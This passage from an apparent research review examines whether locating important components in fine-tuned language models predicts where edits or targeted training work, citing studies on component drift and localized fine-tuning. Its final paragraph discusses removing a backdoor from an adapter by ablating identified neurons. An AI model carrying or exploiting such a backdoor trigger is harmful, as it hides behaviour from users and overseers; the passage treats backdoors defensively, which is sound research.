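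In the last column, a single subtraction at the edit site had at least half the effect of DPO in every model, although neither the source nor the carriers were concentrated there. Finding a good place to intervene is therefore no evidence that training put the behaviour there.

### Important components can move during training

All of these results describe a model after fine-tuning. If researchers could find the relevant carriers in the base model beforehand, they could train only those. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested whether the important components stay the same during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B without adapters and repeatedly measured the causal effects of the connections between weight matrices, which are much larger units than neurons.

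For each stage of training, they added up how far each connection's effect had moved from its starting value. The effects changed substantially on all five tasks, even one about gendered pronouns that the model could already do with over 85% accuracy. Connections involving attention matrices changed much more than those involving MLP matrices.

Zuo and colleagues found the opposite for layers, whose relative importance hardly changed with LoRA training. The two findings are compatible, because a layer can stay important while different matrices inside it become important. LoRA may also change a model less than training every weight does. Neither experiment tracked individual neurons, but it is safer to rank them in the finished model.

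### Does the location predict where an edit will work?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported that where causal methods locate a fact in a model does not predict where an edit will best change that fact. If this holds generally, finding the neurons behind a behaviour may be of little help in changing it.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues support the objection as it applies to further training. They located 800 important components in the original model and fine-tuned only those on arithmetic, while trying to preserve another skill. This gave better accuracy than training the whole model. But training 800 randomly chosen components, with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices, worked about equally well, so the benefit came from training fewer weights.

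They attribute this to changes in which components are important as training proceeds. Locating them too early freezes matrices that would have become important later. To check, they trained the whole model, located the components that mattered at the end, and then trained only those from the start. On the arithmetic task, this did substantially better than using the original locations. Locating components was therefore informative when done at the right stage of training, but a method that requires finishing the training first has little practical use.

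Chen and colleagues also suggest that earlier located edits succeeded because they targeted factual knowledge, which depends more on the relatively stable MLPs. Their evidence is slight. When they made a model forget hazardous biological knowledge, training the located components gave a forgetting score of 73.6%, compared with 71.6% for random ones. For the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, the scores were 95.5% and 95.2%. The gap is larger for knowledge, as they predicted, but small in both cases.

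Another answer to Hase and colleagues is that many methods find the components that carry a behaviour, whereas editing weights requires finding its source. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches by moving only 5% of the tuned components' weights into the base model. Components chosen by transplanting weights consistently restored more instruction following than those chosen by copying activations. This favours looking for sources, but the comparison is somewhat one-sided because the more successful selection method transplanted weights, as did the final test.

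The same match between test and edit helps when the aim is to remove a behaviour from an adapter. Masiak and colleagues verified their sets of neurons by ablating them, and removing the backdoor for good means leaving them ablated. They had therefore already tested the edit and measured its side effects, and did not need to infer from the location that it would work. The objection still applies when the aim is to change the behaviour instead of deleting it, for example by retraining the located neurons so that the model gives a harmless response to the trigger. Ablation shows that the present response depends on those neurons, but not that they are the best ones to retrain.
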